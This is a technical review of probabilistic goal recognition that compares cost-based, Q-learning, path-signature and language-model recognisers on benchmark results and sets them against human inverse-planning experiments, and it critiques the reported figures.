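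| Point | Sigmoid, β = 1 | Cost ratio | Self-adjusting β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal 1, 97% | Goal 1, 45% | Goal 1, 98% |
| 2 | Goal 3, 98% | Goal 3, 36% | Goal 3, 63% |
| 3 | Goal 2, 61% | Goal 1, 37% | Goal 2, 39% |
| 4 | Goal 1, 99.5% | Goal 1, 42% | Goal 1, 60% |
| 5 | Goal 3, 61% | Goal 3 trails goal 1, 36% | Goal 3, 36% |

The repair removes the false certainty, but the most probable goal still changes at the same points, because β multiplies every goal's cost difference by the same number and can't change their order. Masters and Sardina prove this and consider it an advantage, since the method keeps Ramírez and Geffner's ranking. An observer who acts on the most probable goal, however small its lead, would therefore make the same decisions as before.

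The observer is also slow to regain confidence. Suppose the driver circles for ten minutes, then turns north and takes an optimal route to the airport. After the turn, the rationality measure is 10/20, so β is 0.25 and the observer gives the airport a probability of 48% instead of 73%. The measure stays at one half for the rest of the trip, even though the driver makes no more detours. Masters and Sardina leave to future work how an agent that is "back on track" should regain the observer's trust.

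The units of cost still matter, because switching from minutes to seconds changes the cost difference but not the rationality measure. The observer can allow for this by multiplying RM^k by a constant that suits the units.

Another approach is to treat β as unknown and infer it along with the destination. Suppose half of all drivers are careful, with β = 1, and half are careless, with β = 0.1. Wherever they are going, careful drivers circle the block for no reason on 1% of trips and careless drivers on 10%. If the driver turns north without circling, an observer using the Boltzmann policy assigns the airport a probability of 59%. If the driver circles once first, the driver is probably careless, and the airport's probability is only 44%. Bayes' rule lowers the observer's confidence without a special formula, and a long stretch of efficient driving would raise it again. However, the observer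 has to specify in advance what kinds of driver there are and how often each kind wastes time.

A flat posterior can arise for two reasons, whichever method the observer uses. At the start of a trip, all the goals are equally probable because the agent hasn't done anything yet, and the rationality measure is 1. After ten visits to the same square, the goals are nearly equally probable because the agent's behaviour fits none of them well, and the measure is 0.07. The observer should therefore report the measure alongside the probabilities. Masters and Sardina suggest using a very low value as a signal that a person should take a closer look.

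A low value doesn't show why the behaviour fits poorly, though. The agent may be drunk, or it may be acting sensibly given costs the observer doesn't know about, such as a dislike of motorways. The observations may also be false. Masters and Vered recommend reserving the word "noise" for observations of events that never happened, such as when a camera misreads a number plate, because a method that copes with real but wasteful behaviour may not cope with false observations.

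### When the true goal isn't on the list

Poor fit can also mean that the agent is pursuing something the observer hasn't considered. Vered and colleagues write that an agent whose path is far from ideal for a goal is probably pursuing another one. But their program normalises over the listed goals, so it still rates one of them most probable even if the path is far from ideal for all of them. As Meneguzzi and colleagues acknowledge, the standard definition of goal recognition assumes that the list of goals is complete.

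In the grid example, the observer can become almost certain of the wrong goal. The observer's list contains A at (3,3), B at (−3,3) and C at (0,5), but the agent is going from (0,0) to an unlisted square, D, at (4,−2). It moves right four times and down twice, which brings it to D and leaves it as far from A as when it started. The cost differences are 6 for A and 12 for B and C, so with β = 1 the exponential score gives A a probability of 99.5%.

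The rationality measure is 6/12 for this path. With k = 2, β falls to 0.25 and A's probability to 69%. This is less misleading, but 69% is still too high for an agent whose goal is unrelated to A.

If the unlisted goal lies on the way to a listed one, the observer can't tell that the goal is unlisted until the agent stops. An agent going to (2,2) can take an optimal path to A the whole way, so the rationality measure stays at 1.

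One solution is to add a candidate that stands for "none of these". The observer then has to say how an agent with an unlisted goal would behave. The simplest assumption is that it chooses each of the four moves with a probability of one quarter, like an agent with a constant reward. (As with the constant reward, this requires a proper likelihood rather than Q-differences.)

The random agent would make the six moves to D with probability 1/4096, or 0.024%. Under the Boltzmann policy with β = 1, an agent going to A would make them with probability 0.003%. If the observer starts with 10% for "none of these" and 30% for each of A, B and C, the posteriors are 74% for "none of these" and 26% for A. "None of these" becomes the most probable candidate despite its low prior, because an agent going to A would be less likely to take this path than one moving at random.

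But an agent with an unlisted goal doesn't usually move at random. An agent going to D would take this path 1.9% of the time, 78 times as often as the random agent. The observer can use this by spreading the same 10% over many specific squares. If it covered 100 squares, including D, D alone would be about twice as probable as A, even though D's prior was 300 times smaller.

This is quite practical on a map, because one run of a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the costs from one location to all the others. It is much harder in other domains. In the block-stacking problems, for example, the agent could be building any arrangement of the letters, and the observer would need to run a planner for each. Some unlisted aims, such as going for a pleasant drive, aren't destinations at all.

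Elhadad and colleagues also assume a closed list of goals, and describe three kinds of tool a program would need to go beyond it: tests for whether behaviour is unlike anything the known goals produce, methods for discovering new goals from data, and methods for generating new hypotheses during observation. The rationality measure is a simple version of the first, but the agent going to (2,2) shows that behaviour can pass it even when the list is wrong.

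### When the agent knows it is being watched

Masters and Vered call an observer "naïve" if it always assumes that the agent is acting as if unobserved. Liu and colleagues found in experiments that agents acting to mislead lower the probability that such an observer assigns to their true reward function.

Agents that want to help can also cause problems for the repaired formula, because they may exaggerate to show a partner where they are going. Some participants in Ho and colleagues' grid experiment did this by choosing more revealing routes. If an agent going to A moves right three times from (0,0), those moves are optimal for A and wasteful for B and C, and with β = 1 the odds of A against each of them are e⁶, or about 400 to 1.

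If the agent takes a fourth step to the right to emphasize its goal, it adds two moves to the trip to every goal. Under the exponential score, the odds stay at 400 to 1. But the rationality measure falls to 6/8, so with k = 2 the self-adjusting β falls to 0.56 and the odds drop to about 29 to 1. The formula lowers the odds just as it would if the extra step were careless, whereas an observer who knew that the agent was trying to communicate would take the step as further evidence for A.

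## How accurately does the method recognise the goals of planners and trained agents?

On the grid, an observer can work out every Q-value by counting moves. This requires a description of what the agent's actions do, which is often missing for a robot or a video game. Without one, a program can still learn the Q-values by trial and error if it can practise in the environment or a simulator. It trains one learner for each candidate goal before the agent appears, then compares the agent's actions with each learner's Q-values.

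*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* tests a simple version of this called Goal Recognition as Q-Learning (GRAQL). Each learner keeps a table with an entry for every action in every state. After each move, it adjusts the entry for that move towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest entry for the state it reached. The reward is 100 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The learner chooses its moves at random at first and relies increasingly on its table.

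The training is short, at 500 attempts per goal. Training for 10,000 or 30,000 attempts changed plan length by only about 5%, and not always for the better. Whether a learner had reached its goal at least once mattered most, because until then it had no reward to learn from.

### Three ways to compare actions with Q-values

GRAQL's simplest measure, MaxUtil, adds up the Q-values of the observed actions and picks the goal with the highest total. MaxUtil doesn't subtract the state value, so these totals favour goals close to the agent, as do the raw Q-values in Ramachandran and Amir's formula.

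In the grid example, the goals are A at (3,3), B at (−3,3) and C at (0,5). The agent starts at (0,0) and moves up, up and right. With GRAQL's rewards, an action that leaves the agent d moves from a goal has a Q-value of 100 × 0.9^d for that goal.

| Goal | Up | Up | Right | Sum of Q-values | Q-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.0 | 65.6 | 72.9 | 197.6 | 0 |
| B | 59.0 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 183.7 | −13.9 |
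| C | 65.6 | 72.9 | 65.6 | 204.1 | −15.4 |

MaxUtil picks C, and the Q-difference picks A.

GRAQL's other two measures first turn the Q-values into a policy. The paper calls this policy a softmax, but its formula has no exponential and simply divides each Q-value by the sum of the Q-values in that state:

π(a | s) = Q(s,a) / Σ Q(s,a′).

With negative Q-values, this formula would make the worst action the most probable, so GRAQL adds a constant to remove the negative values. When the only rewards are at the goal, no constant is needed and the formula is a Boltzmann policy. The 100 cancels and 0.9^d equals exp(−0.105d), so the score is minus the number of moves remaining, d, and β is 0.105 per move. Such a low β assumes a very careless agent. At (0,0), an agent going to A would move up with a probability of 28% and down, away from A, with 22%.

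One of the two measures is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how much two probability distributions differ. It compares each goal's policy with a policy that always takes the observed actions. If a goal's policy gives an observed action the probability p, the published formula reduces to p log p, and GRAQL picks the goal with the lowest total. A likelihood would use log p, so a higher p would always improve a goal's score. With p log p, a higher p improves the score only up to about 37%. Above that the score worsens, and a policy that is certain to take the observed action scores no better than one that never takes it. On the grid, the careless policy avoids this problem because it gives every move a probability between 22% and 29%. The measure correctly picks A, by a narrow margin.

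The last measure, the divergence point, is the first observed action that has a probability of 10% or less under a goal's policy. The method selects the goal with the latest divergence point. With accurate Q-values, no observed action on this grid has a probability that low under any goal's policy, so all three goals tie.

### Results on 210 problems

The GRAQL tests use three domains: stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a navigation grid called SkGrid. Each domain has ten problems, and each problem has four candidate goals chosen to be hard to tell apart. Every problem comes in seven versions, for a total of 210. Five versions show the recogniser 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of an optimal plan. The other two show half or all of a plan with a detour, in which the agent takes two wrong steps and then two more to recover. The paper calls these detours noise, but they are wasteful behaviour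 by Masters and Vered's definition, because the agent actually takes the steps.

The table compares the method with Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, using F-scores in percent. An F-score combines precision (the share of goals the recogniser returns that are correct) with recall (the share of true goals that it returns).

| Actions seen | Domain | MaxUtil | KL | Divergence point | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
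| 10% | Blocks | 86 | 80 | 87 | 39 |
| | Hanoi | 87 | 90 | 83 | 44 |
| | SkGrid | 60 | 80 | 53 | 59 |
| 50% | Blocks | 100 | 100 | 95 | 64 |
| | Hanoi | 91 | 90 | 87 | 59 |
| | SkGrid | 60 | 80 | 65 | 77 |
| 100% | Blocks | 100 | 100 | 95 | 92 |
| | Hanoi | 95 | 100 | 91 | 65 |
| | SkGrid | 80 | 100 | 67 | 78 |
| 50%, with detour | Blocks | 90 | 40 | 87 | 71 |
| | Hanoi | 95 | 80 | 87 | 56 |
| | SkGrid | 50 | 50 | 48 | 75 |

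KL does best on undisturbed plans, but a detour lowers its score sharply when half of the actions are missing. MaxUtil handles detours better in Blocks and Hanoi, probably because it mostly measures how close the agent is to each goal, and a short detour barely changes that distance. On SkGrid, the planner handles detours best.

The planner's low scores come mainly from ties. With 10% of the actions observed, its answers included the true goal in 90% of the Blocks problems and in all of the other problems, but they usually included several wrong goals too. Ramírez and Geffner would have counted these ties as hits in their own tests. Of GRAQL's three measures, the divergence point was the most prone to ties.

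GRAQL also had more information than the planner, because it received the agent's state along with each action, while the planner received only the actions. A single state from late in a plan can reveal a lot about the goal. When MaxUtil used only the actions, its precision on SkGrid averaged 23%, about the same as guessing among four goals. In Blocks and Hanoi, it still beat the planner on every measure except recall.

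The published figures also suggest that the planner had five candidate goals per problem and the learners four. In Blocks with half of the actions seen, the planner selected the true goal in nine of the ten problems, and half of the goals it selected were right. It therefore selected nine wrong goals and missed one right one, for a total of ten errors. Its accuracy, the share of candidates it classified correctly, was 80%, so the ten errors were 20% of the candidates. That gives 50 candidates across the ten problems, or five per problem.

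These results show that crude Q-values can be enough to tell four goals apart. They don't show that learning beats planning, and none of the three measures is the Q-difference. Having more candidate goals makes the task harder. Elhadad and colleagues compare GRAQL with recognisers trained on demonstrations. In one of their grid tests, with 30% of the trajectory observed, GRAQL's average score fell from 93% with two goals to 57% with six.

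### Recognisers for continuous control

DRACO, the recogniser in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, uses neural networks instead of tables because a table can't hold an entry for every position of a robot arm. It compares the agent's actions with a policy trained for each goal, using minus the distance to the goal as the training reward. It measures the mismatch either as the average gap between the observed actions and actions drawn from the policy, or as the number of standard deviations between each observed action and the policy's average action.

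The paper reports on 540 problems, some on small grids and some with a simulated robot arm that reaches for one of two to four targets. The observed agents were trained by reinforcement learning, with a different algorithm from the recogniser's.

On the grids, DRACO, GRAQL and a planning-based recogniser were all perfect when given at least half of the observations. With 10%, DRACO scored 100% on problems with two goals, GRAQL 75% and the planning-based recogniser 67%. On a map with lava, the planning-based recogniser did best, scoring 87% against 60% for DRACO and 56% for GRAQL.

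DRACO's perfect score from 10% of the path is surprising, because in the two-goal problems an optimal agent can take up to six of its nine steps before its behaviour shows which goal it is pursuing, and 10% of that path is only about one step. This may be because the trained agents and DRACO's policies shared tendencies, such as taking the same route when two were equally short.

The paper also counts DRACO's confidence as an advantage. It defines confidence as the gap between the two highest probabilities, divided by the highest. On the grids, confidence averaged 71% for DRACO, 13% for the planner and 9% for GRAQL. GRAQL's low figure is expected, because these tests set γ to 0.99, which makes β only about 0.01 by the earlier calculation. High confidence is useful only if it matches how often the method is right. On the lava map with 10% of the observations, DRACO's confidence averaged 81%,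 but it named the right goal only 60% of the time.

For the robot arm, GRAQL had to divide space into small cells. Its tables took up about 3,190 megabytes and took 18 hours to train, compared with 8 megabytes and 14 minutes for DRACO, which used a graphics processor. GRAQL did no better with the whole trajectory than with a small part of it, which suggests that its tables had learned little. DRACO did better when given more of the trajectory, and its scores barely changed when the agent took a suboptimal action in 10% or 20% of states.

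Both systems need new training for every new goal. In *Real-Time Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoid this for a robot that drives around a map by training an actor-critic system on randomly chosen destinations. The system can then estimate Q-values for any destination the observer later considers. After each observation, the program adds the observation's Q-value for each candidate destination to that candidate's running total. This is MaxUtil again, so it can favour a destination merely because the robot is near it.

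### Recognising meals and matching paths

*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* comes closest to directly testing the Q-difference on a long list of goals. In its kitchen domain, an agent prepares a meal from 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts, which gives more than 1,000 possible goals. One score the paper tests is exp(c(G) − c(G,O)), the exponential of the simpler cost difference with β = 1. Without discounting, this equals the exponential of the Q-difference.

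In the paper's main model, the agent chooses how to break the meal into smaller tasks, then chooses an order for the resulting actions, and the observer sees some part of the sequence. The first choice follows a Boltzmann distribution, but the experiments gave every option the same cost, so all were equally probable. As Ramírez and Geffner did, the program approximates the likelihood from two plans, one that contains the observations and one that need not contain them.

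The table shows how often each method ranked the true meal first. PANDA-Rec is an earlier recogniser that returns the first goal for which its planner finds a plan containing the observations.

| Share of plan seen | Three-stage model | Cost difference | PANDA-Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 91.3% | 91.5% |

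The cost difference did almost exactly as well as PANDA-Rec. Many meals probably had a plan that contained the observations at no extra cost, so their cost differences were all zero and couldn't distinguish between them. The three-stage model did better than the cost difference early on but worse later. The paper notes that planners generated the test plans to minimise cost, which favours the cost difference.

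To save time, the program used the planner to generate only five candidate meals per problem. With 20% of the plan seen, those five included the true meal 22% of the time, so no scoring method could have identified it more often. The probabilistic methods took an average of 23.9 seconds per problem, and PANDA-Rec took 5.1 seconds.

In a second domain, about emergencies in a county, the new method's top three guesses included the true goal 65% of the time after 10% of the plan. PANDA-Rec was right 30% of the time, but it made only one guess. Both methods reached 100% after 30% of the plan.

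Another approach compares the shape of the agent's path with stored paths. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) generates several good paths to each goal in advance. It summarises each path, and each initial segment of it, as a path signature, a short list of numbers that describes how far the path moves in each direction and how those movements combine. As the agent moves, the program computes the signature of its path so far and favours the goal with the closest stored signature. An optional step, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses the paths in time so that a slow agent's path can match a fast one's.

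Tesch and colleagues tested this on 18 scenarios from the video game StarCraft, after using 10 others to choose the settings. Precision averaged 50.7%, or 53.6% with time warping, compared with 47.9% for the best earlier method and 38.7% for one that calls a planner after every observation. The lead over the best earlier method is small compared with the spread between scenarios, which was about nine percentage points. The basic version took 0.03 seconds of computing during observation, compared with about 20 seconds with time warping and more than three hours for the method that calls a planner.

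The method was less useful in standard planning problems, where a state is a list of true and false facts and has no geometric shape. Its precision was 52%, compared with 45% to 49% for the other methods, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

### Where learned Q-values go wrong

Lewis and Miller point out that learners trained separately for each goal mostly explore the way to their own goals, so their Q-values are inaccurate elsewhere. This is a problem because an observer needs to know how bad an action is for the goals the agent is not pursuing.

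Suppose the agent on the grid continues right from (1,2), and the learner for B has never visited that state. With accurate values, this step has a Q-difference of −12.5 for B. But if every entry for that state is still zero, the Q-difference is zero, as if the step were perfect for B. The Q-difference therefore unfairly favours goals whose learners have explored least. MaxUtil has the opposite bias, because it adds zero for B where it should add 53.

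A neural network fills such gaps by treating an unfamiliar state like similar ones it has seen, which is one reason DRACO did better than GRAQL on the robot arm. Its estimates can still be wrong, and an observer can't tell which ones are wrong from the estimates alone. The observer could record how often each learner visited each state and give less weight to steps in rarely visited states.

GRAQL's tests provide little evidence about how serious this problem is. The agents followed optimal plans or strayed from them by two steps, so they mostly stayed near the routes that at least one learner had practised. An agent that wanders or has an unlisted goal could easily leave the explored area.

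### Do the test plans favour the recognisers?

A recogniser may also score well because the plans in its tests match its assumptions. Abdelwahed and colleagues see this weakness in the standard test sets. In their test with five plans per goal, the landmark-based recogniser was least consistent when given little of each plan. With a tenth of the actions observed, its precision was 57% if it only had to recognise the goal from one of the five plans, and 13% if it had to do so from all five. With complete plans, the figures were 95% and 93%.

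However, some of this drop would occur without any planner bias. A recogniser with an independent 88% chance of being right on each plan would be right on all five only 53% of the time. The program also removed actions at random, so some plans lost more informative actions than others. With a tenth of the actions observed, the recogniser's accuracy was 85% on the old test set and between 76% and 89% on the new one, depending on how many of the five plans it had to get right. The results show that the recogniser is inconsistent across plans, but because the old figure lies within the new range, they are weak evidence that the old tests overstated its accuracy.

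A more direct check uses one planner to build the recogniser and another to produce the agent's behaviour. *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (2022) trains a neural network on plans from a planner called LPG and tests it partly on plans from another planner, LAMA. DRACO's tests also use different algorithms for the agent and the recogniser. This removes some similarities between the agent and the recogniser, but both algorithms are still designed to maximise reward, and a person may not behave like either.

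Rabkina, Kantharaju and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents*, varied how much of the agent's internal reasoning was available to the recogniser, using the video game Minecraft and a disaster-management domain. PANDA-Rec did well when it had access to the agent's own plan. When less of the agent's reasoning was available, a recogniser that parses behaviour like a sentence did better.

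In one of their examples, PANDA-Rec's plan for making bread alternates between harvesting wheat and gathering it. Harvesting twice before gathering is also sensible, but an agent that does this doesn't match the beginning of the plan, so PANDA-Rec doesn't recognise its goal.

### Asking a language model

A language model can attempt goal recognition without a planner or any practice in the environment. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models the rules of a planning domain, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions. They asked each model for goal probabilities that add up to 1, the most likely goal or goals, and an explanation. The problems involved stacking blocks, movements around a campus, deliveries by truck and robots at a dock.

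The method was compared with the landmark-based recogniser. In the table, the first number in each pair is how often the true goal was among the goals named, and the second is precision.

| Recogniser | 10% of actions seen | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% / 39% | 69% / 64% | 99% / 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% / 28% | 77% / 54% | 97% / 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% / 15% | 45% / 32% | 79% / 66% |
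| GPT-4o | 44% / 16% | 36% / 23% | 45% / 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% / 3% | 7% / 6% | 25% / 24% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, did best of the four. Given a tenth of the actions, it found the true goal more often than the landmark method, but only because it named an average of 4.9 goals, compared with the landmark method's 1.3. Given all the actions, the two were about equal. GPT-4o found the true goal no more often with complete plans than with a tenth of the actions. Qwen often returned no usable answer.

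Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ in how well they combine evidence, not in how well they know the domains. The amount of reasoning may also matter. GPT-OSS-20B generated about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and about 900 for GPT-4o. The prompt asked for the probabilities before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't help a model choose them. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list.

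The prompt didn't say that some actions might be missing, either. An incomplete plan can look impossible, for example if the agent puts down a block that it never picked up. GPT-OSS-20B usually ignored such gaps, but in one case it gave every goal the same probability because of them. Qwen sometimes declared the whole sequence impossible and named no goal.

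## Do people infer goals in the same way?

The tests so far scored a recogniser on whether it identified the agent's true goal. Psychologists use the same mathematics to predict which goal a person watching the agent would name, whether or not that person is right. A good model of this kind reproduces people's uncertainty as well as their mistakes.

Baker and colleagues cite some evidence that people expect efficiency even in infancy. In experiments, babies aged six to twelve months expected a moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal. In 2009 they tested whether adults' judgements match the full calculation, which uses a Boltzmann policy for the agent and Bayes' rule for the observer.

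### Aliens in a maze

Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. Baker and colleagues told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. A was in the top right corner, B in the bottom right, and C's position varied between mazes. A wall rose from the bottom edge, and in some mazes it had a gap. When the animation paused, participants chose the most likely goal and rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale. There were 99 animations. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to add up to 1, then averaged the results to compare them with a posterior.

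The gap changed people's ratings in the way inverse planning predicts. When the wall is solid, going over the top is the shortest way to both A and B, and people rated the two about equally. When there is a gap, an alien going to B should use it, so people who saw the alien go over the top rated B lower. The alien took the same path in both cases, and the only difference was whether it could have gone through the gap.

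Four models were compared on how well they predicted the ratings. The fixed-goal model assumes, as goal recognition usually does, that the alien has one goal throughout. The changing-goal model lets the alien switch goals after any step. The subgoal model allows for one place that the alien wants to visit on the way to its goal. The movement-cue model uses only the latest step and favours whichever goal that step approaches.

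Two more experiments used similar mazes. In one, 16 people saw a whole path and then rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people watched up to four complete paths by one alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with the average ratings on animations not used to set the model's parameters.

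| Model | Rating the current goal | Rating an earlier goal | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Movement cue | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal model matched people's judgements least well in each experiment, although the difference between it and the subgoal model was negligible in the second. It has to treat every detour as a mistake. When an alien went over the wall despite the gap in it and then turned towards B, people immediately switched to B as the likely goal. The fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely, because it treated the earlier steps as strong evidence against B.

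The movement cue did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment, because in most animations the latest step points to the same goal as the whole path. The difference came from a small group of animations in which the alien had gone over the wall instead of through the gap, and its latest step fit A and B equally well. Under the movement cue, A and B were about equally likely, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, so they had remembered the unused gap.

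In some cases in the route experiment, the alien passed through the same unmarked spot on every trip. People expected it to go there again if the detours were long and began from different places, but not if a wall explained the bend in its path. The fixed-goal model failed here because it always predicts the direct route.

Choosing a different best model for each experiment gives the theory a lot of freedom. To check whether the choice was arbitrary, Baker and colleagues calculated how well each model explained the aliens' movements, without using anyone's ratings. The changing-goal model explained them best in the first two experiments and the subgoal model in the third. These were also the models that best matched people's ratings, so participants may have adapted their assumptions sensibly to what they saw.

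The best value of β also changed, from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third, so a programmer who wants to predict people's judgements in a new task can't simply reuse β from an old one.

### Inferring beliefs as well as goals

These models assume that the agent knows the maze. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In its main example, a student wants lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck, and at most two come to campus on any day. He can see the Korean truck from his office. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and walks back to the Korean one. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food and had expected the Mexican truck to be behind the building. A recogniser whose list of possible goals contained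 only the two trucks present could not infer this.

The model treats the student as a POMDP agent who is unsure where the trucks are. For each of many combinations of preferences and initial beliefs, it updates the beliefs according to what the student can see at each step and calculates how probable his walk would be.

Sixteen participants rated 73 such scenarios, judging how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed was in the far parking spot. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two simplified versions and with a formula based on movement cues.

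| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The full model was the only one that did well on both. Removing the cost of walking made the predictions about beliefs much worse, because a long walk around a building is informative only if the student would rather not make it. Predictions based on movement cues matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model's did, but they fell mostly into two clusters, with little variation inside either.

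The 0.91 correlation for desires rests on less evidence than 73 scenarios suggest. The scenarios belong to seven types, such as going straight to the nearest truck. People's ratings of desires hardly varied within a type, so the smaller variations in layout added almost nothing to the test. The model got the seven broad patterns right, but once the researchers controlled for type, its predictions had almost no correlation with those ratings (0.07). The researchers also left out five scenarios in which the student's behaviour didn't fit a rational agent, so the results don't show how people interpret such behaviour.

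In a second, harder test, the 176 participants couldn't see the food carts and had to work out from a person's path which of three carts stood where. They knew which food the person preferred, and that the two best-liked carts might be closed. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the 114 average ratings, and no rival model's correlation exceeded 0.63.

### Where people depart from the model

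*Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) studies tasks in which a goal can be reached in many ways, unlike a small maze, where an observer can easily think of all the sensible routes. In its opening example, a robot is collecting parts for either an orange key or a green one. The robot could have taken a shorter path to collect the orange parts, so inverse planning favours green. Nakahashi and Yamada expect people to say orange, because people consider only a few plans that are easy to predict and overlook the shorter path.

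Their own model adds a preference for predictable plans. In its formula, a plan is more predictable when less of it remains after the observed actions. They tested the model with 47 people on nine tasks in which an agent collected coloured shapes to assemble a product. Participants rated four possible products in each task, giving 36 average ratings. These ratings correlated at 0.77 with full inverse planning and 0.92 with the new model. Full inverse planning also tended to do worse when the agent still had more types of part to collect.

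However, Nakahashi and Yamada designed the tasks to make the two models disagree, so 0.77 is not an estimate of how well inverse planning predicts people in general. The denominators in their published formulas also seem to be swapped. Given a plan, the probabilities of all possible action sequences should add up to 1, but the formula for full inverse planning divides by a sum over plans. The formula for predictability should divide by a sum over plans, but it divides by a sum over action sequences. If this is only a misprint, the result stands, but if the program used the same formulas, the losing model wasn't full inverse planning.

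People also did poorly on the much larger maps that Liu and colleagues used, which were 49 or 100 squares across and had three or five possible destinations. The researchers recruited 69 people online and showed them a quarter, half or three quarters of a path. Even when the agent was going straight to its destination, participants were less accurate than the algorithm, and after a quarter of the path they were close to chance.

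Liu and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to calculate the best routes, which an algorithm can do easily. But they warned participants that the agent might hide its destination, and three of the four kinds of agent did. Someone who expects to be misled has good reason to discount an apparently direct path. Because all participants received the warning, the study can't distinguish poor calculation from reasonable suspicion. Participants also had little incentive to study the maps closely.

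People may also predict an agent's actions partly from its habits. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, participants watched an agent and could then accurately report which features of its surroundings it preferred. But goal inference alone didn't explain their predictions of its next action. The best explanation combined goal inference with policy learning, which means learning which action the agent tends to take, whatever its reasons.

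### Choosing actions so that people understand them

If an inverse-planning program infers goals as a human viewer does, actions that lead it to infer a goal should lead people to infer the same one. Chandra and colleagues tested this with their animations of a robot and a piece of cheese in a kitchen. To show a helpful robot, their program searched for moves that kept the simulated viewer's probability of "helping" as high as possible throughout. For comparison, they made animations in which each character pursued its goals efficiently.

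The 98 participants could answer that the robot was helping, hindering or indifferent, or that the animation was unclear. The table shows how often they gave the intended answer.

| Intended meaning | Chosen to be understood | Ordinary animation |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 73% | 6% |
| Hindering | 62% | 29% |
| Indifferent | 73% | 75% |

Ordinary animations failed to show helping because a helpful robot often has nothing to do. If the cheese can reach its tile alone, the robot goes about its own business and looks indifferent. For the same reason, ordinary animations already showed indifference well.

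In another test, 35 people watched a hopping lamp drag a box uphill. The program had adjusted the lamp's movements so that a light box would seem heavy. Of the viewers, 96% thought this lamp had a heavier load than a lamp pulling an equally light box normally, and 69% thought its load was heavier than a box that actually weighed five times as much.

A search for the most convincing actions tends to exploit any flaw in the simulated viewer, so a poor model of people would probably have produced animations that made no sense to them. Chandra and colleagues had to fix one such flaw by adding hypotheses in which a character moves at random, because otherwise the simulated viewer would have attributed a purpose to irrational behaviour. But the ordinary animations were a weak comparison, since nobody had designed them to be clear. The study also didn't try other models of the viewer, so a simpler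 one might have worked as well.

Robots can use the same principle. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* describes studies by Anca Dragan and colleagues in which a robot arm exaggerated its path to show early on which object it was reaching for. People who worked with the arm found the collaboration more fluent and preferred these paths to the shortest ones. Clearer plans are usually less efficient, so a designer has to decide how much efficiency to give up.

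### What a high correlation can support

Inverse planning predicts people's average judgements well in small mazes and simple stories, but this doesn't show that people compute anything like it. In the 2017 study, Baker and colleagues make no claim about the steps people go through. They suggest that a viewer might, for example, first infer what the student wants while assuming little about his beliefs, and then work out what he must have believed. Exact planning in a POMDP is generally intractable, so people presumably use shortcuts.

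Average ratings can also match a calculation that nobody performed. If 70% of viewers are certain that the goal is A and the rest are certain that it is B, the average rating for A is 70%, the same as if every viewer had calculated a posterior of 70%. In Nakahashi and Yamada's study, full inverse planning correlated at 0.77 with the average ratings, but its average correlation with an individual participant's ratings was only 0.51. Some of that drop is noise, which averaging removes. But participants also differed in which model fit them better, and a few matched full inverse planning more closely than the predictability model.

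The measured correlation of 0.77 is uncertain because it is based on only 36 ratings. If those ratings were independent, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.58 and 0.87. But Nakahashi and Yamada's ratings came in groups of four from the same task, so they weren't independent, and the real range is probably wider.

Correlation also ignores scale. If people's ratings range from 20% to 80% and a model's predictions are those ratings scaled linearly to a range of 40% to 60%, the correlation is still 1. The model would pick the same most likely goal as people but badly understate their confidence. This matters for a robot that has to decide whether a person is sure enough of the robot's goal to step out of its way.

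A model's fit to people's behaviour is easier to judge if we know how well people agree with one another. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), people played a treasure hunt in which they could search for themselves or pay a small cost to watch a better-informed player. The paper's model infers that player's goal and predicts how long it is worth watching. Over 54 versions of the game, the model's correlation with people's average behaviour was 0.83, while the averages of two halves of the participants had a correlation of 0.80 with each other. A perfect model would have scored about 0.9 or higher, because a model has no noise of its own and this one was compared with the average of everyone, which is less noisy than the average of either half.

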